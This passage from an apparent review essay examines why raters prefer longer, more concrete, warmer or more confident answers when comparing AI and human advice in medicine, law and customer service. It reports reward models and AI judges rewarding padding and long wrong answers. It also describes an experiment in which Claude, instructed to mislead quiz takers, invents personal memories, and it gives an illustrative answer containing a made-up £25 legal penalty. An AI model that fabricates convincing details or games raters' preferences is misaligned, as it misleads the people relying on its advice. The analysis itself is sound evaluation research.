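In some of the published examples, the extra words clearly helped. When someone asked about bleach in the eye, the physician advised flushing it and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT's answer explained how to flush the eye and for how long, and listed the symptoms that needed urgent attention, but left out the number. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer.

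The advantage is less clear in a pair about a head injury. The physician listed warning signs and told the person to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. ChatGPT gave a similar list within a much longer answer about concussion. The three evaluators, who were also coauthors of the study, rated the physician's answer higher for quality on average (4.67 against 4.33), yet all preferred ChatGPT's. They rated it much higher for empathy, which may explain the choice, but Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could have mistaken extra length for empathy.

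### The check on longer physician answers

A fourfold difference in length could account for much of ChatGPT's lead. Ayers and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with only the longer physician answers:

| Physician answers included | ChatGPT's win rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.6% | 3.7 to 1 |
| Longer than the median | 71.4% | 2.5 to 1 |
| Longest quarter | 62.0% | 1.6 to 1 |

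One-line answers from some physicians therefore don't fully explain why raters preferred ChatGPT's answers. But the check doesn't show which answers raters would have preferred at equal length, because even the longest physician answers were mostly shorter than ChatGPT's. The longest quarter of physician answers started at about 62 words. Given the overall average and quartiles, that quarter can't have averaged much more than 174 words, and probably averaged well below that.

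The groups also differed in more than length. A physician who wrote 150 words may have had more time, known more about the condition, or been answering a question that needed more explanation. The check could understate the effect of length, because a gap in length remained, or overstate it, because the longer physician answers were probably better in other ways.

The result for the longest quarter is also imprecise. It is based on about 49 questions, and its published interval of 54.0 to 69.3 seems too narrow to account for agreement between evaluators who judged the same question.

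A later study of the same answers suggests that apparent effort mattered. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, asked trained coders to rate 65 of the pairs on 13 features without telling them who wrote each answer. The largest difference was in how hurried the answers seemed, with the physicians' averaging 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT's 1.11.

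The researchers also asked 1,454 members of the public to each rate one answer for empathy. For both sources, seeming unhurried was one of a group of features that predicted higher ratings. Those groups also included features such as reassurance or collaborative language, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of seeming unhurried. The coders' impression may also have been accurate, since the physicians were volunteers and many were probably in a hurry.

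### Diminishing returns

If raters mainly dislike answers that are too short, extra length should help a brief answer more than one that is already long. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined this with 59 messages from electronic health records. Thirty members of the public rated their satisfaction with the clinicians' original replies and with replies written by a model. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, or a few sentences, and the model's 1,471. Average satisfaction was 3.05 out of 5 for the clinicians' replies and 3.96 for the model's.

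People were more satisfied with longer replies from clinicians, by 0.23 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length (*p* = 0.002). For the model's replies, the increase was 0.10, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Kim and colleagues suggest that extreme brevity may lower satisfaction. If so, adding a sentence or two to a very short reply can supply something the patient needs, while lengthening an already long reply adds little.

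Chance could easily produce the gap of 0.13 between the two coefficients in samples of this size, and Kim and colleagues didn't test the difference. The coefficients also use different units, because a standard deviation of length was 199 characters for clinicians' answers and 392 for the model's. Per 100 characters, the estimates are about 0.12 and 0.03 standard deviations of satisfaction, which fits diminishing returns better than the original figures do.

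The results by specialty fit less well. In internal medicine, length had almost no relation to satisfaction (a coefficient of 0.006), even though clinicians' replies were shortest there, at 146 characters, and extra length should have helped most. With only 78 ratings, this could be noise. The overall pattern may also depend on why replies vary in length. Clinicians probably write longer replies when they have more to explain or more time, whereas a model that always writes several paragraphs may vary in length for reasons unrelated to quality.

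Patients in another study judged length directly. Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, collected 200 questions about bariatric (weight-loss) surgery in Germany, which specialist physicians and GPT-4o answered. Each of the 189 patients surveyed received ten questions with both answers and wasn't told who had written them. Patients rated length from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal.

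| | Physicians | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in characters | 262 | 607 |
| Length rating (3 is ideal) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Completeness, out of 5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Clarity, out of 5 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Preferred by patients | 64.9% for GPT-4o, 18.5% for physicians | 16.6% rated both equally |

Patients found the physicians' answers too short and GPT-4o's slightly too long. If these ratings rise steadily with length, the ideal length is between 400 and 500 characters. The physicians' answers were shorter than that even on hard questions, where they averaged 345 characters. GPT-4o's answers were longer than the ideal but still won, which suggests that raters penalize a missing explanation more than a few unnecessary sentences.

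Patients also found GPT-4o's answers much more complete, but an independent specialist, who didn't know the source either, found the two sets similar in completeness and accuracy. Patients may need explanations that a specialist would take for granted. They may also assume that a longer answer is more complete when they can't check what is missing.

One published pair shows how hard this is to judge. A patient asked whether the antibiotic cefuroxime was safe to take after surgery. The physician explained that a bypass can reduce how well medication is absorbed, but that cefuroxime should still work well enough. GPT-4o answered that the drug is usually fine and advised the patient to check for allergies, follow the instructions and watch for side effects. That advice applies to almost any medicine, and the answer didn't mention absorption, which is the main reason the surgery might matter.

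### Adding words without adding content

Studies of existing answers can't separate length from content, so some researchers have edited answers to change one but not the other. Most of these experiments compare models' answers with each other, and many use models as judges.

For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used GPT-4o to write wordier versions of answers to 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. Reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The researchers made similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and asked three people to judge each pair. Across all five features, the average correlation between choosing an answer and the exaggerated feature was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People seem less swayed by these features than models trained on human choices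 are, though the averages don't show how people responded to length alone.

Padding an answer without changing its content is difficult. In one of Bharadwaj and colleagues' examples, a ten-word sentence about the benefits of exercise grew to 41 words and gained a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a reference to cortisol. A rater might choose the longer version for the recommendation or reject it for the jargon, and neither choice would be a reaction to length.

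*Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two kinds of pairs to distinguish a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In 50 pairs, the longer answer was a padded version of the shorter one with no new facts. In the others, the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one, so the longer one was more complete. A judge that chose by length alone would pick the longer answer in both kinds of pairs. Claude came closest to separating the two preferences. It slightly preferred answers without padding and chose the complete answer 96% of the time. All five model judges could recognize completeness when the longer answer was also the better one. Older judges could fail when the longer answer was worse. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 systematically favored long wrong answers over short correct ones.

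Researchers can also shorten the answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 news articles and four model judges compare the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of decided pairs. After the models revised their summaries to within 10% of a fixed length, the longer one won only 57%. Bias may not explain the whole drop, because a longer summary can include more of the article's facts, and shortening it may remove them.

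### When the longer answer is worse, and when it loses

Expert raters also tend to choose longer answers, which can be a problem when longer answers contain more errors. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians chose between two models' answers to medical questions. The chosen answers tended to be longer, yet 49.6% of the clinicians' accuracy ratings for longer answers were failures, compared with 24.1% for shorter ones. The gap was similar for harmlessness.

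Failures were also more common on longer questions, so difficult cases may have produced both longer answers and more mistakes. These figures therefore don't show that length made the answers worse. Elhassan and colleagues also found that "surface" features, in which they included length, clarity and completeness, predicted clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. But a clinician may prefer a clear, complete answer for reasons that aren't superficial.

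Longer answers don't always win. ChatGPT's medical answers in HC3 lost most comparisons despite being more than twice as long as the human ones. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, physicians outperformed ChatGPT on real questions about drug treatment, although their median answer length was 77 words and ChatGPT's was 186. That study's evaluators recognized the chatbot's answers at least 98.6% of the time, so their opinions of chatbots may have affected their judgments.

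Extra completeness also seems to matter less when the human answers are already good. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers about inflammatory bowel disease as more complete than doctors' answers but preferred them only 48.4% of the time (interval 45.9 to 50.9). They rated 69% of the doctors' answers good or very good, whereas Ayers and colleagues' evaluators gave those ratings to only 22% of the physicians' answers on Reddit. The two studies used different evaluators and questions, but their results fit diminishing returns from completeness.

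Even on Reddit, evaluators could prefer a short answer to a long one. One person asked about a cough that had lasted several weeks and made it hard to sleep. ChatGPT wrote a long answer suggesting seeing a health professional, drinking fluids, using a humidifier and avoiding irritants. In a few sentences, the physician named a decongestant to try for a few days and said the cough might be mild asthma if it was worse at night. Two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's answer.

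## How concrete and specific wording affects the choice

Raters may have preferred the physician's short answer about the cough because it was more specific than ChatGPT's. People also call such answers "concrete" or "practical", but an answer can have one of these qualities without the others, and not all of them make it more useful.

### Concrete, specific, tailored and actionable

Concreteness is the degree to which words refer to things that people can see, touch or picture. Specificity is how narrowly a statement picks out a case, step, quantity or person. If a shop assistant says "I'll go look for that", the wording is neither concrete nor specific. "That t-shirt" is more concrete because the customer can picture a t-shirt, and more specific because it rules out trousers and hats. "That t-shirt in grey" is more specific still.

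More concrete wording is usually more specific too, but a phrase can have one quality without the other. "Interest of 8% a year" is specific but gives the reader nothing to picture. "Put it on paper" is easy to picture but doesn't tell the tenant what to write.

An answer is tailored when its details fit the asker's situation. "In grey" is tailored only if the customer wanted grey. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, marketing professor Jonah Berger gave "I'll help you with that" as an example of untailored language, since it works equally well for a canceled flight and a missing pair of shoes. GPT-4o's advice about the antibiotic cefuroxime was also untailored.

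Actionability is how readily the reader can act on an answer. Even the most specific reply about the t-shirt gives the customer nothing to do. The tenant can act on "Call your local housing office" tomorrow, even though it is less specific than a paragraph on the history of deposit law.

### Scoring concreteness from word lists

Researchers often measure concreteness with word norms, which are lists of scores based on people's ratings of how concrete individual words are. Packard and Berger (2021), in *How Concrete Language Shapes Customer Satisfaction*, used a list that covers more than 85,000 English words on a scale from 100 to 700. "Anything" scores 290, "drink" 548 and "coffee" 602. Among verbs, "go" scores 309 and "walk" 497. A program looks up each word in a text and averages the scores.

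These averages match people's impressions fairly well. When three judges rated the concreteness of 100 replies from customer-service staff, their ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.71.

An average of words' concreteness scores ignores how the words fit together. "The landlord must pay you" and "you must pay the landlord" contain the same words and get the same score. The score also doesn't depend on whether a statement is true or relevant to the question. Naming the tenant's legal right makes an answer more specific but may lower its score, because legal terms are abstract. Word norms are also a poor guide to numbers, although a deadline or a sum of money may be the most specific part of an answer.

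### What concrete wording does in customer service

Packard and Berger's research is useful here because its first outcome was a helpfulness rating from the person who had asked for help. An American online clothing retailer gave them 200 recorded calls, 50 for each score on a four-point scale of how helpful the customer had found the employee. They could use 185 of the recordings.

Packard and Berger found that customers gave higher ratings when employees used more concrete words. An increase of one standard deviation in concreteness went with a rating about 9% higher. But concreteness alone accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings, and the result became less certain after they adjusted for more than 50 features of the call, customer and employee. They report *p* = 0.026 for the adjusted result, but that appears to be a one-sided value. The usual two-sided value for their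 test statistic of 1.95 is about 0.05.

They also examined 941 emails from customers of a Canadian retailer, along with the employees' replies. A one-standard-deviation increase in a reply's concreteness was associated with about $10 more spending over the next 90 days, or $4 in a more cautious analysis. The adjustments may not remove every other explanation. For example, a customer who asks about a particular sofa may already be close to buying it, and the question also makes it easy for the employee to write concretely.

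Experiments avoid this problem. In one, 481 people imagined finding a t-shirt they liked, but not in the color they wanted. Each person read one of six replies from a shop assistant. The table shows participants' concreteness rating for each reply, out of 7, and the reply's average score from the word norms.

| Reply | Participants' rating | Word-norm score |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll go look for that" | 4.77 | 295 |
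| "I'll go search for that" | 5.00 | 298 |
| "I'll go search for that top" | 5.15 | 328 |
| "I'll go search for that t-shirt" | 5.77 | 353 |
| "I'll go look for that t-shirt in grey" | 6.01 | 366 |
| "I'll go search for that t-shirt in grey" | 6.09 | 368 |

Satisfaction and willingness to buy rose by roughly 0.6 points on a seven-point scale from the least concrete reply to the most concrete. The assistant hadn't found the shirt in any of the six versions, so the customers were responding to the wording and what it implied.

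Packard and Berger argue that concrete words imply the employee has listened. Participants who read more concrete replies rated the employee higher on personal attention and on understanding their needs, and these ratings statistically explained much of the gain in satisfaction. The inference is reasonable when the speaker is a busy employee. Packard told YFile, his university's news site, that someone who isn't paying attention "can't really reference the things they care about".

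If this explanation is right, concrete words shouldn't help when they reveal that the employee wasn't listening. A further experiment tested this with 415 people, who imagined they had ordered black dress shoes and wanted to add grey pants. The employee said this wasn't possible, but the customer could cancel the first item and submit a new order. In half the replies, the employee mixed up the two products. When the employee got the products right, naming them rather than saying "clothing" and "footwear" raised satisfaction from 3.62 to 4.10 out of 7. When the employee mixed them up, naming them made the employee seem to have listened less, and satisfaction went from 3.41 to 3.10, a drop that wasn't statistically significant.

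Participants could notice this mistake because they knew what they had ordered. Someone who asks for legal or medical advice usually can't check the answer this way. People may mark an answer down for a detail that contradicts the question, but take a false detail about the law as a sign of care.

The listening explanation also needs some adjustment for language models. An employee has to make an effort to remember which shirt the customer wanted, so mentioning it is evidence that they listened. A model can easily restate the details of every question, even when its advice is generic. An outside rater may still see the restatement as a sign that the writer took the problem seriously.

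None of these experiments measured a win rate, but we can roughly estimate one from an earlier version of the shoes-and-pants experiment. In that version, 206 people rated how helpful the employee's response was. The reply that named the products averaged 3.87 out of 7, and the vague one averaged 3.15. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a random person who read the concrete reply would give a higher rating than a random person who read the vague one about 61% of the time. A rater who saw both replies might choose the concrete one more often than that, because the difference would be easy to spot.

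### Concrete chatbots

Concrete language has similar effects when people know they are dealing with a machine. The American Marketing Association's *Chatbots That Use More Concrete Language Improve Customer Satisfaction* summarizes three experiments from 2023. Chatbots that used more concrete language seemed more competent and made customers feel more competent. Customers were also more satisfied, more willing to use the chatbot and more likely to find shopping efficient.

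In the examples, the concrete chatbot introduces itself as "Oscar, the chatbot of X brand", asks whether the customer needs help with bookings, requests or services, and ends with "Thank you for your booking; see you next Friday." These phrases also add information: the list shows the customer what the chatbot can do, and the mention of Friday lets them catch a mistake in the booking. Part of the improvement may therefore come from better service, which a rater would be right to reward.

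Chatbots that used concrete language did about as well as human employees who used less concrete language. Concrete wording may have made up for a disadvantage of being known to be a chatbot. If so, a model with the same wording might beat a vaguer person when raters don't know which answer came from the model. This is only a guess about longer answers to harder questions, because the chatbots and employees were compared in scripted service exchanges.

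### Do concrete statements seem truer?

A rater might also choose a concrete answer because it seems more likely to be true. In 2010, Hansen and Wänke reported that students in Switzerland judged trivia statements truer when the wording was concrete. The effect among the 46 participants was 0.48 standard deviations, with a wide 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.78.

*The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment with many more people. It used the original 52 statements and added some about places closer to its British and American participants. Each statement had a version with an action verb, such as "The Roe River flows into the Missouri River," and a more abstract version with the same content, such as "The Roe River is a tributary of the Missouri River." Participants saw only one version of each statement and rated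 it from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The researchers excluded statements that participants said they already knew about.

The wording made almost no difference. Among 246 in-person students, concrete statements averaged 3.57 and abstract ones 3.54. Among 220 people online, the averages were 3.66 and 3.63. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations in person (interval −0.03 to 0.18) and 0.11 online (interval −0.01 to 0.22). A tiny effect is possible, but one as large as the original estimate is very unlikely for these statements.

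Henderson and colleagues provide good evidence that swapping an abstract verb for a concrete one barely affects belief. Their evidence about adding details is weaker, because they kept the content the same. A made-up date or sum of money adds a new claim, and readers may take its precision as a sign that the writer looked it up.

Evidence is less clear on whether concrete wording makes readers think an answer is truer. Packard and Berger cite research in which concrete medical messages made the source seem more credible, but also a later study that didn't support this. In their own experiment with 206 people, participants found the concrete reply more helpful but not significantly more factual (*p* = 0.10).

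Abstract language is sometimes more persuasive than concrete language. *Want to convince?* (2010) describes research by Schellekens, Verlegh and Smidts, who found that abstract recommendations of a product had more effect on people's intention to buy it. Packard and Berger explain the idea with a car. "High quality" suggests the whole car is good, while "does not rust" praises only one feature. For the same reason, a tenant might find "you have a strong case" more encouraging than a precise account of one missed deadline.

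### Answers that people feel able to follow

An answer can be easy to act on without being correct. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) had experts judge whether models' answers were correct and asked people with relevant experience whether they could follow the answers. Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of devices, accounts or online services to watch, harass or control someone, here a partner or former partner.

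The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. Experts rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and found at least one fault in most of them. In 21 cases, for example, models recommended a VPN, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, account hijacking or harassment, although it doesn't stop any of them. This advice is specific and fairly easy to follow, but a person who followed it would still be exposed.

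In the survey, 114 survivors each rated five answers to other people's questions. They rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be, on four-point scales scored from 0 to 3. Aimee's answers received the highest average confidence, 2.35, and Ruth's the lowest, 1.98. Experts judged Aimee's answers unsafe more often than any other model's (74% of a sample of 43), usually because a warning was missing. Aimee's lead in confidence over Claude and GPT-4o was not statistically significant, so the contrast between survivors' confidence and experts' safety judgments deserves little weight.

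Prakash and colleagues then compared the ratings of perfect and imperfect answers and found no significant differences. This could mean that people feel equally able to follow good and bad advice, but the study was too small to establish that. Only 22 of the answers were perfect, and with three or four ratings each, they received about 70 or 80 of the 570 ratings.

The study could have missed a real difference in confidence ratings, which had a standard deviation of around 0.85. By a rough calculation, even if the researchers had pooled all four models and every rating were independent, the margin of error for the difference would have been about 0.2 points either way. The true difference would have had to be about 0.3 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A difference that large is close to the whole gap between Aimee and Ruth.

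The actual comparisons were less sensitive because the researchers also split the answers by model, which produced eight groups and 28 comparisons. Aimee had only two perfect answers, with perhaps seven ratings in total, so the margin for comparing its perfect and imperfect answers would be about 0.6 points. The null result makes a very large overall difference unlikely, but there could still be a smaller one that matters in practice. It doesn't support the claim that survivors can't tell good advice from bad.

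Also, unlike the experts, the participants judged whether they could carry out the advice. Many of the answers' faults were omissions, such as not warning that spyware can sometimes survive a factory reset. Adding that warning makes an answer more complete but can make it harder to follow, so a person could notice that one answer was better and still feel less able to act on it.

Participants' comments show how much actionability depends on the reader. One model suggested getting a separate phone plan, and a participant replied that this would be difficult "when my spouse is paying the bills" and could start an argument. The suggestion was specific but didn't fit her situation. Participants raised the fear of making things worse 72 times, and 71 comments described answers as overwhelming, including 41 about Ruth's answers. Agreement between participants who rated the same answer was poor,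 perhaps because they were imagining different homes and budgets.

The study included no human answers, so it can't show whether models or people give more actionable advice. It does suggest a problem with using outside raters, because someone who has never shared a phone plan with an abusive partner may see a clear list of steps and not realize which one is dangerous.

### Two answers of equal length

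Matching the length of two answers doesn't remove differences in specificity. Suppose the tenant lives somewhere with a free dispute service and no legal penalty for late repayment of a deposit. The first answer is general and correct:

"Write to your landlord and ask for the deposit back by a fixed date. Keep a copy of the letter. If the landlord refuses or doesn't reply, contact the deposit dispute service, which is free."

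The second is more specific but includes an invented penalty:

"Email your landlord tonight and ask for the deposit within 14 days. Say that you have waited two months and that the law adds £25 for every late day. On day 15, contact the free dispute service."

Both answers have 37 words. The second is easier to act on because it says when to write, how long to wait and what to do next. It also refers to the two months the tenant mentioned. A rater who prefers it for these reasons is responding to real advantages.

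The £25 is different because it is useful only if it is true. If it is false, the tenant might quote it in an email, and a landlord who knows the law could then dismiss the whole complaint. The tenant might also turn down a fair offer while waiting for money that nobody owes. A rater who doesn't know the law has no obvious reason to treat the £25 differently from the 14 days, and may see both as signs that the writer knows the subject.

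Some of these details are easier for a rater to check than others. "Two months" comes from the question, so any careful rater can see that it is right. "Within 14 days" is a suggested deadline, so the rater only has to judge whether it is sensible. The £25 is a claim about the law, which the rater has to look up. Researchers could ask raters to check only details of this last type, which would take much less time than checking every sentence.

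A direct comparison of the two answers can't show how much the invented penalty affected the choice. For that, researchers would need versions that change specificity and correctness separately, at the same length:

| | Correct | With a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| General | Write and ask for the deposit by a fixed date | Also says that the law adds a penalty |
| Specific | Email tonight and allow 14 days | Also says that the law adds £25 a day |

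Suppose raters choose the specific, correct version over the general, correct one 70% of the time. If adding the false claim to the specific version lowers that figure only to 66%, most of its advantage would come from its useful steps, but raters would have barely penalized an error that could harm the tenant. If the figure fell to 30% instead, raters would be favoring the specific version only when its details were right.

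### What the evidence covers

No published experiment appears to have varied concreteness in this way when comparing model and human answers. The idea that models win because they are more concrete therefore rests on observation, such as the remark in the HC3 paper about ChatGPT's concrete suggestions. The preference for actionable steps in Community Alignment is also observational, and models wrote all the answers in that dataset.

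Ratings of help pages provide some indirect support. In *The Magic of Knowing When to Use Concrete vs. Abstract Language* (Behavioral Scientist, 2023), Berger describes an analysis of thousands of technical-support pages in which readers rated more concrete pages as more helpful. This result is hard to interpret because his examples also differ in how difficult their topics are. The concrete page is called "Check your battery and charge your watch" and the abstract one "About the security partial trust allow list". Charging a watch is much easier to explain than security settings, so readers might have preferred the first page even if both were equally concrete.

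Specific details don't always decide which answer raters prefer. On a question about bleach in the eye, raters preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's, even though only the physician gave the number for Poison Control.

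## Tone, confidence and beliefs about who wrote the answer

An answer that lacks the most useful detail can still win if raters like its tone. Telling a tenant "I'm sorry, two months is a long time to wait for your own money" doesn't help them get the deposit back, but it may make the rest of the answer more welcome. Raters may also favor an answer that sounds confident or that they believe a person wrote.

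### Warmth in physicians' and ChatGPT's answers

The coders who found the physicians' Reddit answers more hurried than ChatGPT's also scored their tone, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). These are some of the averages that Ruben and colleagues report:

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 |
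| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 |
| Praise for seeking help | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 |

Validation means acknowledging that the person's feelings make sense, and directive language means telling them what to do. Much of ChatGPT's lead in warmth could come from length, because the coders took frequency into account and an answer four times as long has room for more sympathy. Length doesn't explain why the physicians used more directive language, since their answers were far shorter.

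Members of the public gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' answers 2.60. If the gaps between paired answers roughly follow a bell curve, ChatGPT's answer had the higher average on about 71% of questions. That is fairly close to the 78.6% that Ayers and colleagues found with health professionals, although the 71% isn't a win rate, because each participant read only one answer.

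ChatGPT's answers received higher empathy ratings when they contained more validation, reassurance, listening and praise. Clear steps and directive language were not significantly related to these ratings.

An answer can also contain sympathetic phrases without addressing what worries the person. In one pair, a 28-year-old whose cardiologist was checking for a narrowed aorta was frightened after reading that people who weren't treated as infants live to 35 on average. ChatGPT called the anxiety understandable and recommended a thorough evaluation by a cardiologist, which the person was already getting, but it didn't discuss the figure of 35. The physician reassured the person by explaining that the figure describes people who *never* get treatment, and that the person seemed to have avoided the usual complications so far.

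Raters can find an answer more empathic without finding it more helpful. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a comparison in which lay people rated ChatGPT's answers about sleep as both more empathic and more helpful than sleep specialists' answers. Professionals also rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathic, but they found the specialists' answers more helpful.

### Validation and action in relationship advice

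ChatGPT's lower score for directive language is consistent with a much larger comparison in van Nuenen's *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026). Van Nuenen compared the highest-voted substantial comment on each of 11,565 posts from the Reddit forum r/relationship_advice with advice from four inexpensive models made by Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

He used word lists to count phrases that give permission to act, such as "you can leave", and phrases that validate, such as "that sounds really hard". Permission phrases outnumbered validating ones by five to one in the Reddit comments, but in the models' advice validating phrases were more common, by about four to one.

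Most of this reversal comes from the sympathy in the models' answers. The models used phrases of empathy and validation more than 100 times as often as the commenters did, which would flip the ratio even if both recommended the same amount of action. But a separate measure suggests that the models did recommend less action. Van Nuenen compared language about leaving a partner with language about staying, and found a "leave ratio" of 0.58 for the Reddit comments and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. On 153 posts where commenters overwhelmingly favored leaving, many of which were about control, infidelity or threats to safety, the ratio was 0.87 for the top comments and between 0.34 and 0.57 for the models.

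One woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behavior and told her to start making an exit plan. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano wrote that her frustration was understandable, and suggested a conversation about boundaries and couples counseling.

Reddit users upvote bluntness, so the human baseline is more directive than most advice from friends or counselors would be. The models also received only the text of each post, without instructions about style. In a test on 500 posts, van Nuenen asked them to respond like a commenter on the forum. This narrowed the gap in recommendations to leave by 38%, but moved the balance between validation and permission to act further from that of the Reddit comments.

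No one rated this advice for helpfulness, so it can't show which style raters would prefer. Their preference may depend on what they are asked. In the follow-up by Kumar, Vold and colleagues, a model that had learned when to comfort and when to challenge improved on longer-term help but not on immediate preference. Raters might choose the sympathetic answer if they imagine what the woman wants to hear tonight, but the exit plan if they imagine her in six months.

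### How sure the writer sounds

People often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion by people and models on questions with checkable answers. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers gave the answer they had argued for.

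| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger when it was misleading people, partly because there was little room for improvement above 85%. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of answers right. Human persuaders arguing for the wrong answer reduced this to 62.4%, and Claude reduced it to 55.1%.

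Human persuaders used hedges such as "maybe" and "probably" about 40% more often than the models did, but Liu and colleagues found no significant relation between hedging and whether quiz takers followed the advice. Words of extreme certainty, such as "absolutely" and "totally", did predict whether they followed it. Claude used more of these words, and they statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its overall lead of nearly 8.

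Even that figure is uncertain. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders about 14, and messages with extreme words may differ in other ways too. The word lists are also crude. The list for extreme certainty omits "definitely", which Claude uses repeatedly in the published chats, and the list of hedges includes "about", which often has nothing to do with doubt. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 used extreme words more often than Claude, but quiz takers didn't follow it significantly more often than they followed people overall. They did follow it more often when it argued for wrong answers (34.7% against 28.2% for people).

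The published chats also show that persuaders can convey confidence by making up reasons to believe them, which a count of confident words would miss. Claude, told to argue that Darwin's ship was not the *Beagle*, named the *Endeavour* and added, "i remember studying this in my history of science class". A human persuader with the same task said the ship was the *Terrier* and claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the captain.

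Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about a point with each question, mostly because people became less willing to follow it to wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. They could tell Claude was wrong because they already knew some of the answers. A rater who compares two answers on an unfamiliar subject may never notice a mistake, and so would have no reason to start trusting a confident writer less.

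Other studies find that people trust models' advice even when it is wrong. In an experiment described in *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025), 300 people who didn't know the source rated AI-written medical advice as more trustworthy and satisfying than doctors' advice, even when the AI was wrong. The researchers warn that a fluent, confident tone can hide errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated model advisers as more reliable, persuasive and likeable than human ones. The models' messages were about four times as long as the humans', so tone is again only one possible reason for the ratings.

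Rewarding confidence would be reasonable if writers sounded surer when they were more likely to be right. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, were poor at matching how sure they sounded to how likely they were to be right, unless researchers prompted them carefully. Human experts often have good reason to hedge. For *Objection Overruled!* (2025), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues collected advice on British law from three lawyers and GPT-4o. One question concerned a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The lawyer who answered presumed this meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, and explained what would follow if so. GPT-4o accepted the asker's name for the law and described an offense under it. A lay rater could easily read the lawyer's "I presume"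 as weakness.

Models sometimes sound less confident than people. In van Nuenen's data they hedged more than the Reddit commenters, the reverse of the result in the quiz experiment, where Liu and colleagues had instructed their models to persuade. Van Nuenen's models had only a stranger's account of a relationship, and Reddit users had voted for the most certain-sounding human replies. If raters do reward certainty, that preference could help models on factual questions and hurt them on personal ones.

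### What a label changes

Studies that tell people who wrote an answer, and sometimes mislead them about it, can measure the effect of authorship directly. Ruben and colleagues told some participants that a physician had written the answer and others that a chatbot had, regardless of the real source. The averages are out of 5:

| Real source and rating | Labeled "chatbot" | Labeled "physician" |
|---|---|---|
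| ChatGPT, empathy | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician, empathy | 2.33 | 2.58 |
| ChatGPT, trust | 3.58 | 3.94 |
| Physician, trust | 2.76 | 3.12 |

The physician label raised ratings of ChatGPT's and physicians' answers by a similar amount, but the text mattered more than the label. ChatGPT's answers led on trust by 0.82 points when both carried the same label, and by 0.46 points when both were labeled accurately.

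The size of the label effect is less certain than the table suggests. Ruben and colleagues kept only participants who passed several checks, including correctly recalling the stated author. Of these, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal, the checks removed many more people from the chatbot groups, and those who remained may have differed from those removed.

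Lawyers and law students reacted more strongly in a Czech experiment by Harasta, Novotná and Savelka (2024), *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*. The 75 participants compared two acknowledgements of debt, one brief and one more detailed, both written by people. Half saw the brief one labeled "AI-generated" and the detailed one "human-crafted", and the others saw the labels swapped.

The label on each document was two words at the top and bottom of the page. Participants scored the document with the human label higher for correctness 35 times and the one with the AI label higher 7 times, with 33 ties. For language quality, the split was 43 to 6, with 26 ties. If we drop the ties, the human label has a win rate of 83% for correctness. If we count each tie as half a win, the rate is 69%, which is still a large effect.

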